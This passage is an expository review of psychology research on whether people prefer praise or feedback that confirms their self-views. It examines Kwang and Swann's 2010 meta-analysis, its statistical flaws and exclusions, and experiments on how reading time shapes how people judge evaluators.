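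### Six studies side by side

Kwang and Swann report effects for several other studies that measured both belief and feeling. The table shows four of them alongside the midterm and anagram studies. The belief columns give perceived accuracy, except for the anagram study, where Kwang and Swann list attributions.

| Study | Participants | Belief: favourability | Belief: consistency | Feeling: favourability | Feeling: consistency |
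|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreland and Sweeney, 1984 | 166 | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Robinson and Smith-Lovin, 1992 | 75 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Jussim and colleagues, 1995 | 172 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Woo and Mix, 1997 | 72 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Quinlivan and Leary, 2005 | 81 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Campbell, Lackenbauer and Muise, 2006 | 103 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.10 |

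The feeling columns vary little across studies. Every study has a clear favourability effect on feeling, and none has a consistency effect larger than 0.10 in either direction. The belief columns vary much more. Consistency has the larger effect in four studies, but favourability does in the midterm study and in Woo and Mix's.

Some of the zeros in the feeling column may stand for small effects in either direction. Kwang and Swann also enter the speech experiment's consistency effect on mood as exactly 0.00, although the published averages differ by about 2 points, or a correlation of roughly 0.09. They may have entered zero when the original researchers reported only that an effect was not significant.

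Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the speech experiment using the same evaluations and questions. Gregg cites an unpublished 1999 follow-up by Pinel and Swann in which people with negative self-views became more anxious after flattering feedback, at least when it came from a credible source.

Self-esteem can also affect feelings in the opposite direction from what self-verification theorists expect. *High self-esteem buffers negative feedback* (Brown, 2010) reports three studies in which people with low self-esteem felt more distress after negative outcomes than people with high self-esteem did. The studies covered both everyday and experimental setbacks, and Brown found the difference in both implicit feelings and self-reports. If agreement with a low self-view softens bad news, as it seemed to when parents criticised their adolescent children, another effect outweighed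 it here. People with high self-esteem may find one failure easier to bear because they can think of many successes.

### When people think self-esteem matters

Vaughan-Johnston and Jacobson (2021), in *Naïve beliefs shape emotional reactions to evaluative feedback*, asked why favourable feedback feels good. They suspected the answer lies partly in people's beliefs about self-esteem. Someone who thinks high self-esteem is vital to a good life has more reason to be upset by a bad result than someone who thinks it hardly matters.

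They tested this in three samples, and the published statistics imply about 650 participants in the main analysis. Some participants read a passage presenting self-esteem as good, others read one presenting it as not so good, and a control group read about attitudes to nuclear power. The researchers had first tried a neutral passage about self-esteem as the control, but in pilot tests it also led people to think about why self-esteem is important. After the reading, participants received positive or negative feedback about their intelligence.

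People's feelings depended more on whether feedback was favourable when the researchers led them to see self-esteem as more important. This effect appeared in prevention-based emotions, which run from tense to relaxed. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured people's beliefs about self-esteem instead of changing them. Among people who thought self-esteem important, positive feedback improved these emotions by 0.61 units compared with negative feedback. The difference was 0.16 units, and not statistically reliable, among people who thought it less important.

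Judgements of validity were instead related to people's self-esteem. When judging validity, those with high self-esteem favoured positive over negative feedback more than those with low self-esteem did. This consistency effect appeared even though the researchers measured general self-esteem and gave feedback only about intelligence. A loose match between self-view and feedback therefore does not always eliminate the effect, which makes the mismatch a less convincing explanation for the midterm result.

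This result is arguably better evidence for Shrauger's split than the weak correlation between mood and accuracy in the speech experiment. Beliefs about the importance of self-esteem changed how strongly people felt about feedback, while self-esteem itself was tied to how valid they found it. The result fits less well with the fast, crude threat detector that Swann and colleagues proposed, because reading a short passage about self-esteem changed people's emotional reactions, so fairly abstract beliefs can affect them.

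### Doubting a surprising claim without wanting to

So people's judgements of accuracy often depend on their self-views, though not in every study. Self-verification theorists attribute this to a wish to have those self-views confirmed. The rival explanation is that people compare new claims with what they already believe and doubt the surprising ones.

A simple probability calculation shows how much the rival explanation can account for. Suppose Dana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she comes across as awkward. She thinks her classmate is equally likely to be perceptive, and right about people 90 per cent of the time, or to be guessing, and right half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the following results.

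| What the classmate tells Dana | Chance that the remark is true | Chance that the classmate is perceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "You came across as awkward" | 90% | 60% |
| "You came across as charming" | 37% | 34% |

Omar thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that he comes across as awkward, so his figures are the same as Dana's with the two remarks swapped. Together, their figures produce a full consistency effect on perceived accuracy and another on the evaluator's perceived competence. Neither calculation includes what Dana or Omar wants to be true. The competence ratings in the speech experiment show that students did more than restate their self-views, but they aren't evidence of a motive either.

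Gregg calls his version of this argument raison oblige theory, after *noblesse oblige*, because he holds that reason imposes obligations on believers. He warns against inferring a motive from behaviour that happens to match it. People reluctantly give up their free time to do administrative work because they feel obliged to, and he thinks depressed people accept criticism with the same reluctance. Everyone needs ordinary reasoning to get through the day, and if it already explains the results, there is no need to propose a special motive for self-confirmation.

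The dispute is part of a wider one about whether biases in people's views of themselves come from "hot" motivation or "cold" reasoning. Alicke, Sedikides and Zhang discuss the wider dispute in connection with self-enhancement, where researchers have also generally taken findings as evidence of a motive.

Self-verification theorists can accept the arithmetic and still argue that it is incomplete. As Gregg describes their account, the wish for confirmation biases people towards seeing self-consistent feedback as accurate and informative. Kwang and Swann also cite evidence from outside the laboratory that people divorce partners who see them too positively as well as those who see them too negatively. Comparing beliefs explains why a wife might think her admiring husband is mistaken, but not why she would divorce him.

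Gregg argues that feeling understood is close to what people mean by intimacy, so they would naturally feel closer to a spouse who sees them as they see themselves. This does less to explain the divorces. Kwang and Swann suggest that a spouse who admires their partner too much may expect more than the partner can deliver. A person could have this practical worry without being attached to a low self-view for its own sake.

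*Toward a Resolution of Self-Enhancement and Self-Consistency Processes* (Kaufman, 1989) describes a result from work with Baumgardner and Levy that neither account predicts. Participants received feedback on their personality from a computer program or a partner and then rated its source. Some put their rating forms, unsigned, in a box marked "Confidential", and others signed theirs and handed them to the experimenter. People with high self-esteem rated sources of praise as more accurate, intelligent and likeable. People with low self-esteem favoured the source of praise only when someone else would see their answers. In private, they rated it no more competent than the source of criticism.

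Bayes' rule doesn't account for whether an audience is present, and a wish for confirmation should not lead people to side with praise that contradicts their self-view. Kaufman's explanation is that people with low self-esteem were trying to feel better by defending themselves in public. In a further experiment, people whom the researchers led to defend themselves publicly reported a greater improvement in how they felt than those who did so privately. If Kaufman is right, people don't always say what they believe when asked about accuracy, and the private ratings are the better guide to what these people thought.

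To separate a motive from ordinary reasoning, researchers would need cases where the two predict different ratings. They could compare people's beliefs about themselves with equally firm beliefs about someone else. Suppose Dana is equally sure that she and her cousin are awkward, and a stranger calls them both charming. Ordinary reasoning should lead her to doubt both remarks equally, but a need for a stable view of herself should make her doubt the remark about herself more.

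Certainty is less useful for telling the two accounts apart, because both predict stronger effects for self-views that people hold firmly. A firm belief takes more evidence to shift, and self-verification theory applies only to firm self-views. In the speech experiment, Swann and colleagues found that certainty made no difference to any reaction. This result counts slightly against both accounts, although the students all came from the extremes of the scale and may have varied too little in certainty for an effect to show.

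Importance would be a better test of whether people are motivated to protect their self-views. A man can be completely sure that he is bad at table tennis and not care. Ordinary reasoning would lead him to doubt a compliment on his backhand as much as one that contradicted an equally certain belief about his character. The motive would not predict equal doubt if he has no wish to protect his view of himself as a bad player. Gregg discusses a study of college roommates in which students with negative self-views were more committed to roommates who shared those views, but only when the views were both certain and important to them. He treats certainty and importance as two signs of how earnestly a person holds a belief, but the table tennis example suggests that a belief can be certain without being important. The roommate study would support the motive if importance affected commitment among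 students who were equally certain.

Researchers could also vary the credibility of the praise. Very credible praise should persuade even a doubtful person who is only weighing evidence, and she should be pleased to have been wrong. Someone who needs to keep her self-view should find it more threatening than less credible praise. Pinel and Swann's unpublished finding of more anxiety after credible flattery points towards this need. Gregg suggests that these people were anxious because they realised they were not entitled to believe the compliment. But credible praise would entitle them to believe it, so his explanation would fit better if the anxiety had followed praise from a source they distrusted.

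## The 2010 meta-analysis: how large each effect is on each measure

Some of these experiments found that people with negative self-views believed criticism more than praise, and others did not. Most had fewer than 200 participants, so chance could explain part of the disagreement. A meta-analysis deals with this by putting the results of many studies on a common scale and averaging them. Kwang and Swann conducted one to test the claim that people's wish to think well of themselves routinely overrides their wish to have their self-views confirmed.

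### From separate studies to one average

Kwang and Swann searched five databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and asked other researchers for anything they had missed. They could use a study only if it included a measure of participants' self-views and reported enough statistics to calculate both effects. For cognitive reactions, 45 studies qualified, and they excluded another 26 that lacked usable statistics.

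The meta-analysis compares effects on a common scale, the correlation r. The standard conversion from an F value is r = √(F / (F + df)), where df is the error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of participants minus the number of groups. In the speech experiment, the favourability effect on mood had an F of 15.92 with 92 degrees of freedom, which gives √(15.92 / 107.92), or 0.38, the figure Kwang and Swann list. The consistency effect is converted the same way, using the F value for the interaction between feedback and self-view. The formula can't produce a negative number, so the analyst has to add a minus sign when an effect is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

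They then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight. Stake's 236 students count more than three times as much as the 72 participants in Woo and Mix's study.

Kwang and Swann calculated each average twice, first with every usable study and then without those they considered unfair tests. They excluded seven studies of cognitive reactions from the second calculation. In one, participants received no negative feedback. Another manipulated a partner's mood instead of giving feedback, and a third measured how useful participants found the feedback for self-improvement rather than how accurate they thought it was. A fourth was the midterm exam study.

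These are the final averages. The last two rows come from studies of couples.

| Reaction | Studies | Favourability effect | Consistency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reactions | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Affective reactions | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

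The first two rows fit Shrauger's proposal that consistency matters more for what people think of feedback, while favourability matters more for how they feel about it. For feedback seeking, which covers the evaluations and evaluators people look for, the two effects are about equally strong, although the balance differs between studies where people made choices and those where they gave ratings.

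The first two rows each show both effects. Favourability has some influence on beliefs, and consistency has some influence on feelings, which the speech experiment was too small to detect reliably.

### What the averages imply for someone like Dana

The two effects can be combined to predict the gap between responses to praise and criticism among people with negative self-views. The favourability effect is the average of the gaps for people with positive and negative self-views, and the consistency effect is half the difference between those gaps. Subtracting the consistency effect from the favourability effect therefore gives the gap for people with negative self-views, and adding the two effects gives the gap for people with positive self-views.

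For affective reactions, subtracting gives 0.29 − 0.13 = 0.16 for Dana, and adding gives 0.42 for Omar. Dana should therefore feel better after praise than after criticism, but the difference should be less than half as large as Omar's. For cognitive reactions, subtracting gives 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, so she should favour the criticism slightly. Only the direction and rough size of these results are meaningful, because correlations aren't points on a rating scale and the studies defined a negative self-view in different ways.

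This crossfire is milder than the one in the speech experiment, but many of the other studies used less extreme groups and feedback that matched participants' self-views less closely.

### Accuracy ratings are nearly a tie

"Cognitive reactions" and "affective reactions" each cover several measures, and the results look different when the measures are separated. Two of the affective studies each count towards two rows.

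| Measure | Studies | Favourability effect | Consistency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the feedback | 15 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Attribution of the result | 20 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| General mood | 7 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Negative feelings only | 6 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Positive feelings only | 2 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction with the feedback | 3 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Liking for the task | 3 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
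| Attraction to the evaluator | 6 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The two effects are almost equal on accuracy, the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of belief. The subtraction gives −0.02, so people with negative self-views should find praise and criticism about equally accurate. People with positive self-views should find praise much more accurate than criticism.

Much of the overall advantage for consistency comes from studies of attributions, the causes people give for events. If a conversation goes well, Omar may credit his own charm, while Dana credits the other person's friendliness. These studies supplied about two-thirds of the participants in the cognitive average, and their consistency effect is nearly twice their favourability effect. Consistency also had the larger effect on three other measures, each with one study: attention (0.28 against 0.00), people's tendency to claim better evaluations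 than objective measures supported (0.50 against −0.11) and, by a small margin, recall (0.50 against 0.45).

An attribution is a belief about the cause of a success or failure, and a person can accept a result as accurate while attributing it to luck. So the attribution studies are weak evidence about whether people accept what an evaluator tells them. Their results could also reflect ordinary reasoning, since someone who has always been bad at word puzzles has good reason to suspect that one high score was a fluke.

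Even the tie on accuracy depends on which studies are included, so the averages can't settle which effect is larger. Stake's study makes up a fifth of the accuracy participants and shows a large favourability effect (0.44) and a small consistency effect (0.11). It was poorly suited to detecting consistency because every score in it contradicted the student's own estimate. Without it, the averages become 0.27 for favourability and 0.39 for consistency. But a 1981 experiment by Swann and Read shows the opposite pattern, with a consistency effect of 0.84 and a favourability effect of zero. Dropping only that experiment gives 0.33 for favourability and 0.30 for consistency.

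The pattern is more uniform across the affective measures. Favourability has the larger effect on all of them except attraction to the evaluator. Kwang and Swann class attraction as an affective reaction, although the factor analysis in the speech experiment had linked it to both mood and judgement. Without attraction, the affective averages are about 0.27 for favourability and 0.06 for consistency, so part of the consistency effect in the main table comes from a measure that isn't purely affective.

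The attraction studies also include an outlier, one of Katz and Beach's two studies of romantic attraction, in which the consistency effect was 0.87. The other five studies average 0.27 for favourability and 0.23 for consistency, so the two effects are still fairly even without it.

The slogan that feelings follow praise and beliefs follow consistency is thus about half right. Feelings do depend mainly on whether feedback is favourable, but beliefs depend on both favourability and consistency, which affect judgements of accuracy about equally.

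### Problems in the statistics

Kwang and Swann report that favourability effects on accuracy were significantly greater than consistency effects, but in their final averages the consistency effect is very slightly larger (0.33 against 0.31). The test describes the 19 accuracy studies they had before making any exclusions, in which favourability averaged 0.27 and consistency 0.20. Its 1,831 degrees of freedom fit the 1,832 participants in those studies, not the 1,148 in the 15 studies that remained. The test therefore does not apply to the final averages reported beside it. The tests for cognitive reactions as a whole and for attraction have the same fault.

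A second problem affects all of these tests. They compare results across studies, so the uncertainty of the average depends on the number of studies, but Kwang and Swann divided the spread between studies by the square root of the number of participants. For cognitive reactions, the spread was 0.27. Dividing it by the square root of 4,885 gives a standard error of about 0.004, which is how they got a t value of −17.42 for a difference of 0.067. The t value is the difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are usually considered reliable. Dividing the spread by the square root of the 45 original studies gives a standard error of 0.04, ten times as large.

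Readers can redo the tests from the published correlations by treating each remaining study as one equally weighted case. A minus sign means the consistency effect was larger.

| Reaction | Studies | Recalculated t |
|---|---|---|
| All cognitive reactions | 38 | −3.0 |
| Accuracy only | 15 | −0.8 |
| Attribution only | 20 | −3.3 |
| All affective reactions | 25 | 3.8 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | −1.4 |

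After the correction, the results still support Shrauger's broad contrast, but they no longer support the claims that one effect is stronger than the other on accuracy or that consistency is stronger in feedback seeking.

The entry for the speech experiment, the best-known experiment on the crossfire, also appears to be wrong. It lists accuracy effects of 0.30 for favourability and 0.28 for consistency, but the F values that Swann and colleagues published convert to 0.41 and 0.67. The consistency effect on liking for the evaluator does convert to 0.28, so someone may have copied a figure from the wrong analysis, though the match could be a coincidence. With the right values, the accuracy averages rise slightly, to 0.32 for favourability and 0.36 for consistency. The error therefore understates the support for Swann's own theory.

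The many exact zeros are more likely to help the theory. Of the 25 final affective studies, eight have a consistency effect of exactly 0.00, and only one has a favourability effect of 0.00. Of the 38 cognitive studies, seven have a favourability effect of exactly zero, and only one has a consistency effect of zero. Real data rarely produce this many exact zeros. If some of them stand for small positive effects that the original researchers reported as non-significant, the contrast between feelings and beliefs looks sharper than it should.

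### Who chose the exclusions

Swann founded self-verification theory, and he and Kwang decided which studies had tested it fairly, so anyone who favours the rival theory could reasonably object. On accuracy, the exclusions changed the result from a lead for favourability to a near tie. Almost all of that change came from two of the four excluded accuracy studies, the midterm exam study and the study that had asked about usefulness (Anseel and Lievens, 389 participants).

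Among the seven excluded cognitive studies, however, favourability had the larger effect in three, consistency had the larger effect in three, and one was a tie. Kwang and Swann even excluded McFarlin and Blascovich's experiment, which had supported self-verification, because its measure of self-views did not match the task. The excluded studies favour self-enhancement overall only because the three that supported it were larger, with 615 participants against 193.

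The rules are mostly sensible, but Kwang and Swann applied them unevenly. Their objection to the midterm study's statistics applies as much to the students' feelings as to their beliefs, yet they removed the study only from the cognitive analysis. They dropped Cast and Burke's study from the analysis of relationships because it measured agreement about the roles of husband and wife rather than self-views, but kept it in the affective analysis, where it has the largest sample. They also kept the anagram experiment, which seems to break their rule that the self-view should match the topic of the feedback, because it compared general self-esteem with reactions to a word puzzle.

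These inconsistencies make little difference to the results. Removing the midterm study and Cast and Burke's study from the affective analysis gives averages of 0.30 for favourability and 0.15 for consistency, almost the same as before. In the cognitive analysis, consistency still has the larger effect when all seven excluded studies are restored (0.25 versus 0.19, with a recalculated t of about −2.5). The exclusions did change which effect was larger on accuracy, but that difference was unreliable with or without them.

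Sedikides, Gaertner and Vevea faced the same complaint after they pooled studies from different cultures and concluded that people everywhere self-enhance. Critics replied in *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?* that the analysis had left out studies using methods other than the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above others. When the critics included all the studies, they found no support for the conclusion.

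Kwang and Swann divided the studies of couples by how likely a partner's criticism was to signal rejection. The high-risk group included dating couples, as well as married people judged on their general worth or on qualities such as warmth. The low-risk group included married people judged on specific traits such as intelligence. This division is plausible because a boyfriend of two months may leave Dana if he thinks she is cold, but a husband of ten years can think she is bad at maths without wanting a divorce.

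However, the result depends largely on how the studies were divided. Pooling all 15 entries gives about 0.22 for favourability and 0.12 for consistency. Kwang and Swann found that consistency mattered more in low-risk relationships only because they separated those five studies from the other ten. The small consistency effect in the high-risk group also comes entirely from one study, again by Katz and Beach, with an effect of 0.88. The other nine average slightly below zero. Sorting a new set of couples by risk before looking at the outcomes would be a much stronger test.

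### Is self-enhancement the stronger motive?

Kwang and Swann set out to refute the view that self-enhancement is "prepotent", meaning that it overrides other motives. They attribute this view chiefly to Sedikides and Gregg (2008), though "prepotent" is Kwang and Swann's description. In *Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides and Gregg call self-enhancement a cornerstone of human psychology, but they decline to take a position on whether it has priority over other motives and leave readers to judge the evidence.

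According to Kwang and Swann, other prominent reviews went further and treated a single 1993 article by Sedikides as definitive proof that self-enhancement was the stronger motive. Five of its six studies did not measure participants' lasting self-views, and Sedikides had written that an adequate test of self-verification would have to measure these. In the sixth, the favourability effect was 0.50 and the consistency effect was 0.46. Kwang and Swann are right that this is far too little evidence for such a general claim.

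Their own averages may not settle the matter. Sedikides and Gregg distinguish self-enhancement as an observed effect from self-enhancement as a motive, and compare the two to eating and hunger. An empty plate shows that someone ate, but not that they were hungry, and a hungry person with no food leaves no empty plates. Similarly, people can believe flattering things about themselves only when they think they have grounds to. Dana might badly want the compliment to be true and still rate it inaccurate. The favourability effect on her accuracy rating would then be small because the evidence left her little room to believe the compliment, even though her wish was strong.

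The same distinction weakens the case for a strong self-verification motive. If people doubt surprising claims through ordinary reasoning, as Gregg argues, a consistency effect of 0.33 on accuracy may not reflect a motive. Each of the two effects in the meta-analysis could have several causes, so comparing their sizes can't show which motive is stronger.

Some evidence does link the favourability effect on belief to a motive. Sedikides and Gregg describe work by Peter Ditto and colleagues, who found that people given bad news about their health thought about the result for longer, were more inclined to check it and were more sceptical of it. People did not react this way to similar results for someone else. Ordinary caution about surprising or serious news should apply in both cases, so the extra scepticism about one's own bad news suggests that people judge accuracy partly by what they would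 like to be true.

Defenders of self-enhancement could also argue that feelings, where favourability clearly dominates, are the best guide to what people want. Kwang and Swann reply that feelings are no more revealing than choices or beliefs, and that people may enjoy praise only for what tends to come with it, such as a job, a pay rise or a friend. This second point could be true, but it applies equally to self-verification. People may want others to see them accurately only because it makes life more predictable.

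### The 70 per cent problem

Kwang and Swann could not include the many studies that didn't measure participants' self-views. They argue that a preference for praise in those studies may simply reflect people with positive self-views confirming what they already believe. Most people in most societies have positive self-views, and Kwang and Swann estimate the share in an unselected sample at roughly 70 per cent.

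The distortion can be large. Suppose self-verification is the only motive, and 70 per cent of people have positive self-views. They rate praise 8 and criticism 4, while people with negative self-views do the reverse. Praise then averages 6.8 and criticism 5.2, so the sample as a whole prefers praise by 1.6 points, even though nobody in it wants praise for its own sake.

More than 70 per cent of students may see themselves positively. In the pool from which Swann and colleagues recruited for the speech experiment, the 20th percentile was 51, three points above the questionnaire's midpoint of 48. If the midpoint is a fair dividing line, about 80 per cent or more of those students saw themselves positively. Using 80 per cent instead of 70 in the calculation raises the false preference for praise from 1.6 points to 2.4.

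This shows that such studies are ambiguous, not that they support self-verification. It also raises a doubt about the favourability effects in the meta-analysis. In a study of unselected students, the favourability effect describes people with an average self-view, and the average student's self-view is fairly good. Praise is therefore both favourable to that student and consistent with their self-view. Some of the 0.31 for accuracy could be due to consistency, much as Swann and colleagues suspected of their own result in 1987. The effect on feelings is harder to explain this way, since people's self-views have so little influence on their mood after feedback.

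### After 2010

The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Quantifying self-motives*, Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011) call the preference for self-enhancement over self-verification "contingent", citing the meta-analysis as part of the evidence. They also wrote short questionnaires asking people how much they wanted to see themselves positively, confirm their existing self-views, learn the truth about themselves and improve. People who reported a stronger wish for a positive self-image also tended to report a stronger wish for confirmation. Gregg and colleagues had predicted this because most people see themselves positively, so the same compliment can satisfy both wishes. The two motives should diverge mainly in the minority with very negative self-views.

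Gregg and colleagues cite the 2010 meta-analysis as finding that people who like themselves dislike excessive praise, while Ashokkumar and Swann cite it as finding that people like positive feedback even when it seems overly positive. Both can be right if Gregg and colleagues are describing how people respond to a partner who overrates them, and Ashokkumar and Swann are describing how people feel when they hear the praise.

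No later meta-analysis seems to have repeated the comparison. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues pooled studies on whether self-enhancement is good for people, and found that it goes with better personal adjustment but has mixed effects on relations with others. Zyberaj (2026), in *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing*, reviews how employees process feedback from their supervisors. Neither addresses whether favourability or consistency influences what people believe more. A new analysis would need to recover the statistics missing from 26 cognitive studies, replace the doubtful zeros with real estimates, and let people with no stake in either theory decide what to exclude.

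## Choosing an evaluator: quick and considered decisions

Dana can enjoy the compliment and believe the criticism at the same time. But if both classmates invite her to lunch on the same day, she has to pick one, and her two reactions favour different classmates. In the meta-analysis, favourability and consistency had similar effects on the feedback people sought. That average covers very different decisions, and the choice depends on how long people have to think, what the feedback is about, and what they might lose by spending time with a critic.

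### Hurried and distracted choices

In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert had people choose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. When they had to choose quickly, participants picked the favourable one, regardless of how they saw themselves. With time to consider, those with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one. Participants who were distracted by having to rehearse a phone number while they chose also picked the favourable evaluator, even if they had negative self-views.

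The researchers proposed that the slower check against the self-view needs attention. Hurried people might have just read less carefully, but the phone number task supports the researchers' explanation because it takes up attention without shortening the time.

*When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* (Hixon and Swann, 1993) applied the same idea to judgements of accuracy. The study recruited 46 women who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on the social confidence questionnaire from the speech experiment. Each woman read two evaluations of her sociability, likability and interestingness, supposedly written by graduate students in clinical psychology. One gave her an average of 8.33 out of 10 and the other 5.0, roughly how high and low scorers, respectively, saw themselves. She had either 10 or 45 seconds to read them, and then rated the accuracy of each from −5 to +5.

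| Self-view | Reading time | Accuracy of favourable evaluation | Accuracy of unfavourable evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10 seconds | 2.18 | −0.91 | 3.09 |
| Negative | 45 seconds | 2.25 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Positive | 10 seconds | 3.50 | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Positive | 45 seconds | 3.36 | −0.64 | 4.00 |

After 10 seconds the two groups answered almost alike, with a consistency effect of only about 0.1 points. After 45 seconds the consistency effect was about 1.5 points, but the favourability effect was still larger, having fallen only from 3.2 to 2.5. The women's answers to the accuracy question after 10 seconds therefore reflected very little of what they thought about themselves, even though accuracy is supposed to be the cognitive measure.

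With extra time, women with negative self-views changed their opinion of the unfavourable evaluation but did not come to doubt the praise, which they rated 2.18 in one condition and 2.25 in the other. They ended up finding both evaluations fairly accurate, and the difference between the two was not statistically reliable.

Another experiment in the series casts some doubt on the explanation. Hixon and Swann asked 45 women with fairly low opinions of themselves to rate their own intelligence, looks, athletic ability, social skills and artistic talent. Some had to remember an eight-digit number meanwhile, and others had it on paper. Each had brought a friend, who rated her on the same qualities. The women's ratings correlated with their friends' at 0.71 on average when the number was on paper and 0.43 when they had to remember it. The women who had to remember the number also rated their social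 and artistic abilities higher, relative to their friends' ratings, than the other women did.

The distracted women's answers correlated with the ones they gave at the start of the semester almost as strongly as the rest's did (0.69 compared with 0.74). If distraction keeps people from consulting their self-views, the distracted women's answers should have drifted further. Hixon and Swann attribute the result to the stability of the questionnaire, but the distracted women still had to retrieve those stable answers while remembering eight digits. Perhaps distracted people can recall what they think of themselves and only have trouble checking someone else's opinion against it.

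### Longer thought can bring people back to praise

The other two experiments by Hixon and Swann are hard to reconcile with the idea that quick decisions follow feeling and slow ones follow belief.

In one study, 39 women with negative self-views again had 10 or 45 seconds to consider the favourable and unfavourable evaluations. The researchers told some to think about what kind of person they were, and others to think about why they were that way. Women in the "what" group rated the favourable evaluation as 2.00 points more accurate than the unfavourable one after 10 seconds, but 1.00 point less accurate after 45. Women in the "why" group rated the favourable evaluation as more accurate at both times, by 0.80 points after 10 seconds and 2.67 after 45. Hixon and Swann suspect that the "why" group spent the time explaining their faults away. With only 9 to 11 women in each condition, the figures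 are imprecise, and the 1.00-point difference in favour of criticism could easily be due to chance, but the two kinds of reflection did have reliably different effects.

In the other experiment, forty men with negative self-views learned that they would chat for 15 to 20 minutes with one of two students who had evaluated them. They had 10 seconds, 45 seconds or 3 minutes to look at the evaluations, and then rated how much they wanted to meet each student on a scale from 0 to 10. They preferred the favourable evaluator by 1.46 points after 10 seconds, 0.15 after 45 seconds and 1.64 after 3 minutes.

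Hixon and Swann had predicted this pattern. They argued that 45 seconds is long enough for a man to notice that the critic's view of him is closer to his own, and 3 minutes is long enough for him to notice that this hardly matters in a short chat with a stranger. Swann and Schroeder later made this weighing of advantages and disadvantages the last stage of their sequence.

The explanation depends on how much was at stake, but the experiment did not vary the stakes. In a companion study with higher stakes, interest in the critic rose steadily with time, but the trend was not reliable. The men with 3 minutes may instead have shifted from thinking about "what" to thinking about "why" and started making excuses. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the time, and control what people think about.

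People with negative self-views did not reliably favour the criticism or the critic in any of these experiments. At most they became indifferent. Hixon and Swann reply that the absolute ratings depend on details such as the wording of the evaluations, and that their theory concerns differences between conditions. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less help in predicting whom Dana will have lunch with, because that depends on which classmate she rates higher.

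Accuracy ratings from people who are in no hurry can also differ sharply between experiments. *Do people want to be flattered or understood?* (Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments on whether the consistency effect appears outside Western countries. In the first, 108 Americans and 108 Indians filled in the social confidence questionnaire online. They then imagined that acquaintances, employers and friends had read their answers and written evaluations, which the researchers took from the 1987 speech experiment. Both nationalities showed a consistency effect on accuracy, and it was larger among the Americans. People with negative self-views rated the negative evaluation as more accurate than the positive one. Over the whole sample, people rated the positive evaluation as only slightly more accurate, at 6.75 against 5.88 on an 11-point scale.

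In the second experiment, 44 American and 42 Taiwanese students from the top and bottom quarters of their own country's scores received evaluations they believed were real. The consistency effect appeared again and was about equally strong in both countries. But this time favourability had a much larger effect, with favourable evaluations averaging 7.02 and unfavourable ones 3.19. The published F values convert to correlations of about 0.85 for favourability and 0.56 for consistency.

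Seih and colleagues think the format of the evaluations mattered. The first experiment used words, which left room for interpretation, while the second used only numerical ratings, which may have felt more threatening. The accuracy question also differed. In the second experiment, the students rated how far they "felt understood" by each evaluator, a phrase that suggests some warmth. A person may hesitate to say she feels understood by someone who has just given her a low mark, even if she thinks the mark is fair.

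### Praise for strengths, criticism for weaknesses

Every evaluation so far was about social confidence, so a person with a low opinion of herself had to give up either praise or confirmation. Outside the laboratory, she can often seek feedback about a different quality. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, studied what people do when they have that choice.

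They first found that most people see both strengths and weaknesses in themselves. Among 486 undergraduates who rated themselves on five abilities and qualities, 80 per cent of those with very low self-esteem thought they were above average in at least one, and 65 per cent of those with very high self-esteem thought they were below average in at least one.

In the first study, a computer supposedly analysed the personalities of 42 women, who then said what they wanted to read from its report. They ranked five topics by interest, then picked two of six questions within each topic. Three of the six questions were about the woman's good points ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three were about her bad points. The main analysis covers the 20 or so women who had one clear strength and one clear weakness.

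Half of these women ranked their best quality first, and 5 per cent ranked their worst first. On average, they picked 1.30 favourable and 0.70 unfavourable questions about their best quality, and 0.75 favourable and 1.25 unfavourable questions about their worst. Self-esteem made no reliable difference to which questions they picked, and even women with low self-esteem preferred to hear about their strengths.

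This lets a person satisfy both motives. If Dana thinks she draws well, she can ask about her drawing, and an honest answer will please her and match what she believes. The motives conflict again only if someone brings up her social skills. These results suggest she would then rather hear about her faults than about virtues she doesn't think she has.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than for the first. The preference for unfavourable questions about a weakness fell just short of statistical significance. It disappeared when the researchers included all 42 women, though 29 per cent of them had rated even their "worst" quality as good. The questions are also slightly loaded. A woman who thinks she is hopeless at sports may not see what "greatest asset" could refer to, and may pick the question about her largest problem because it has an answer. She may also pick it because she wants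 to improve.

A study of 48 pairs of college roommates who expected feedback from each other found the same pattern, although the key analysis seems to rest on only 10 people. It also found tentative evidence that the more students asked for unfavourable feedback, the less their roommates wanted to go on living with them.

The third study is closer to Dana's lunch. Students met in groups of four, introduced themselves, and then read evaluations that the other three had supposedly written. One praised the student's best quality, one criticised the worst, and one praised the worst. The 26 students in the analysis then compared the three evaluators as potential partners, two at a time.

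| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Share preferring the second |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a strength, or criticism of a weakness | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Praise for a strength, or praise for a weakness | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Criticism of a weakness, or praise for a weakness | 61.5% | 38.5% |

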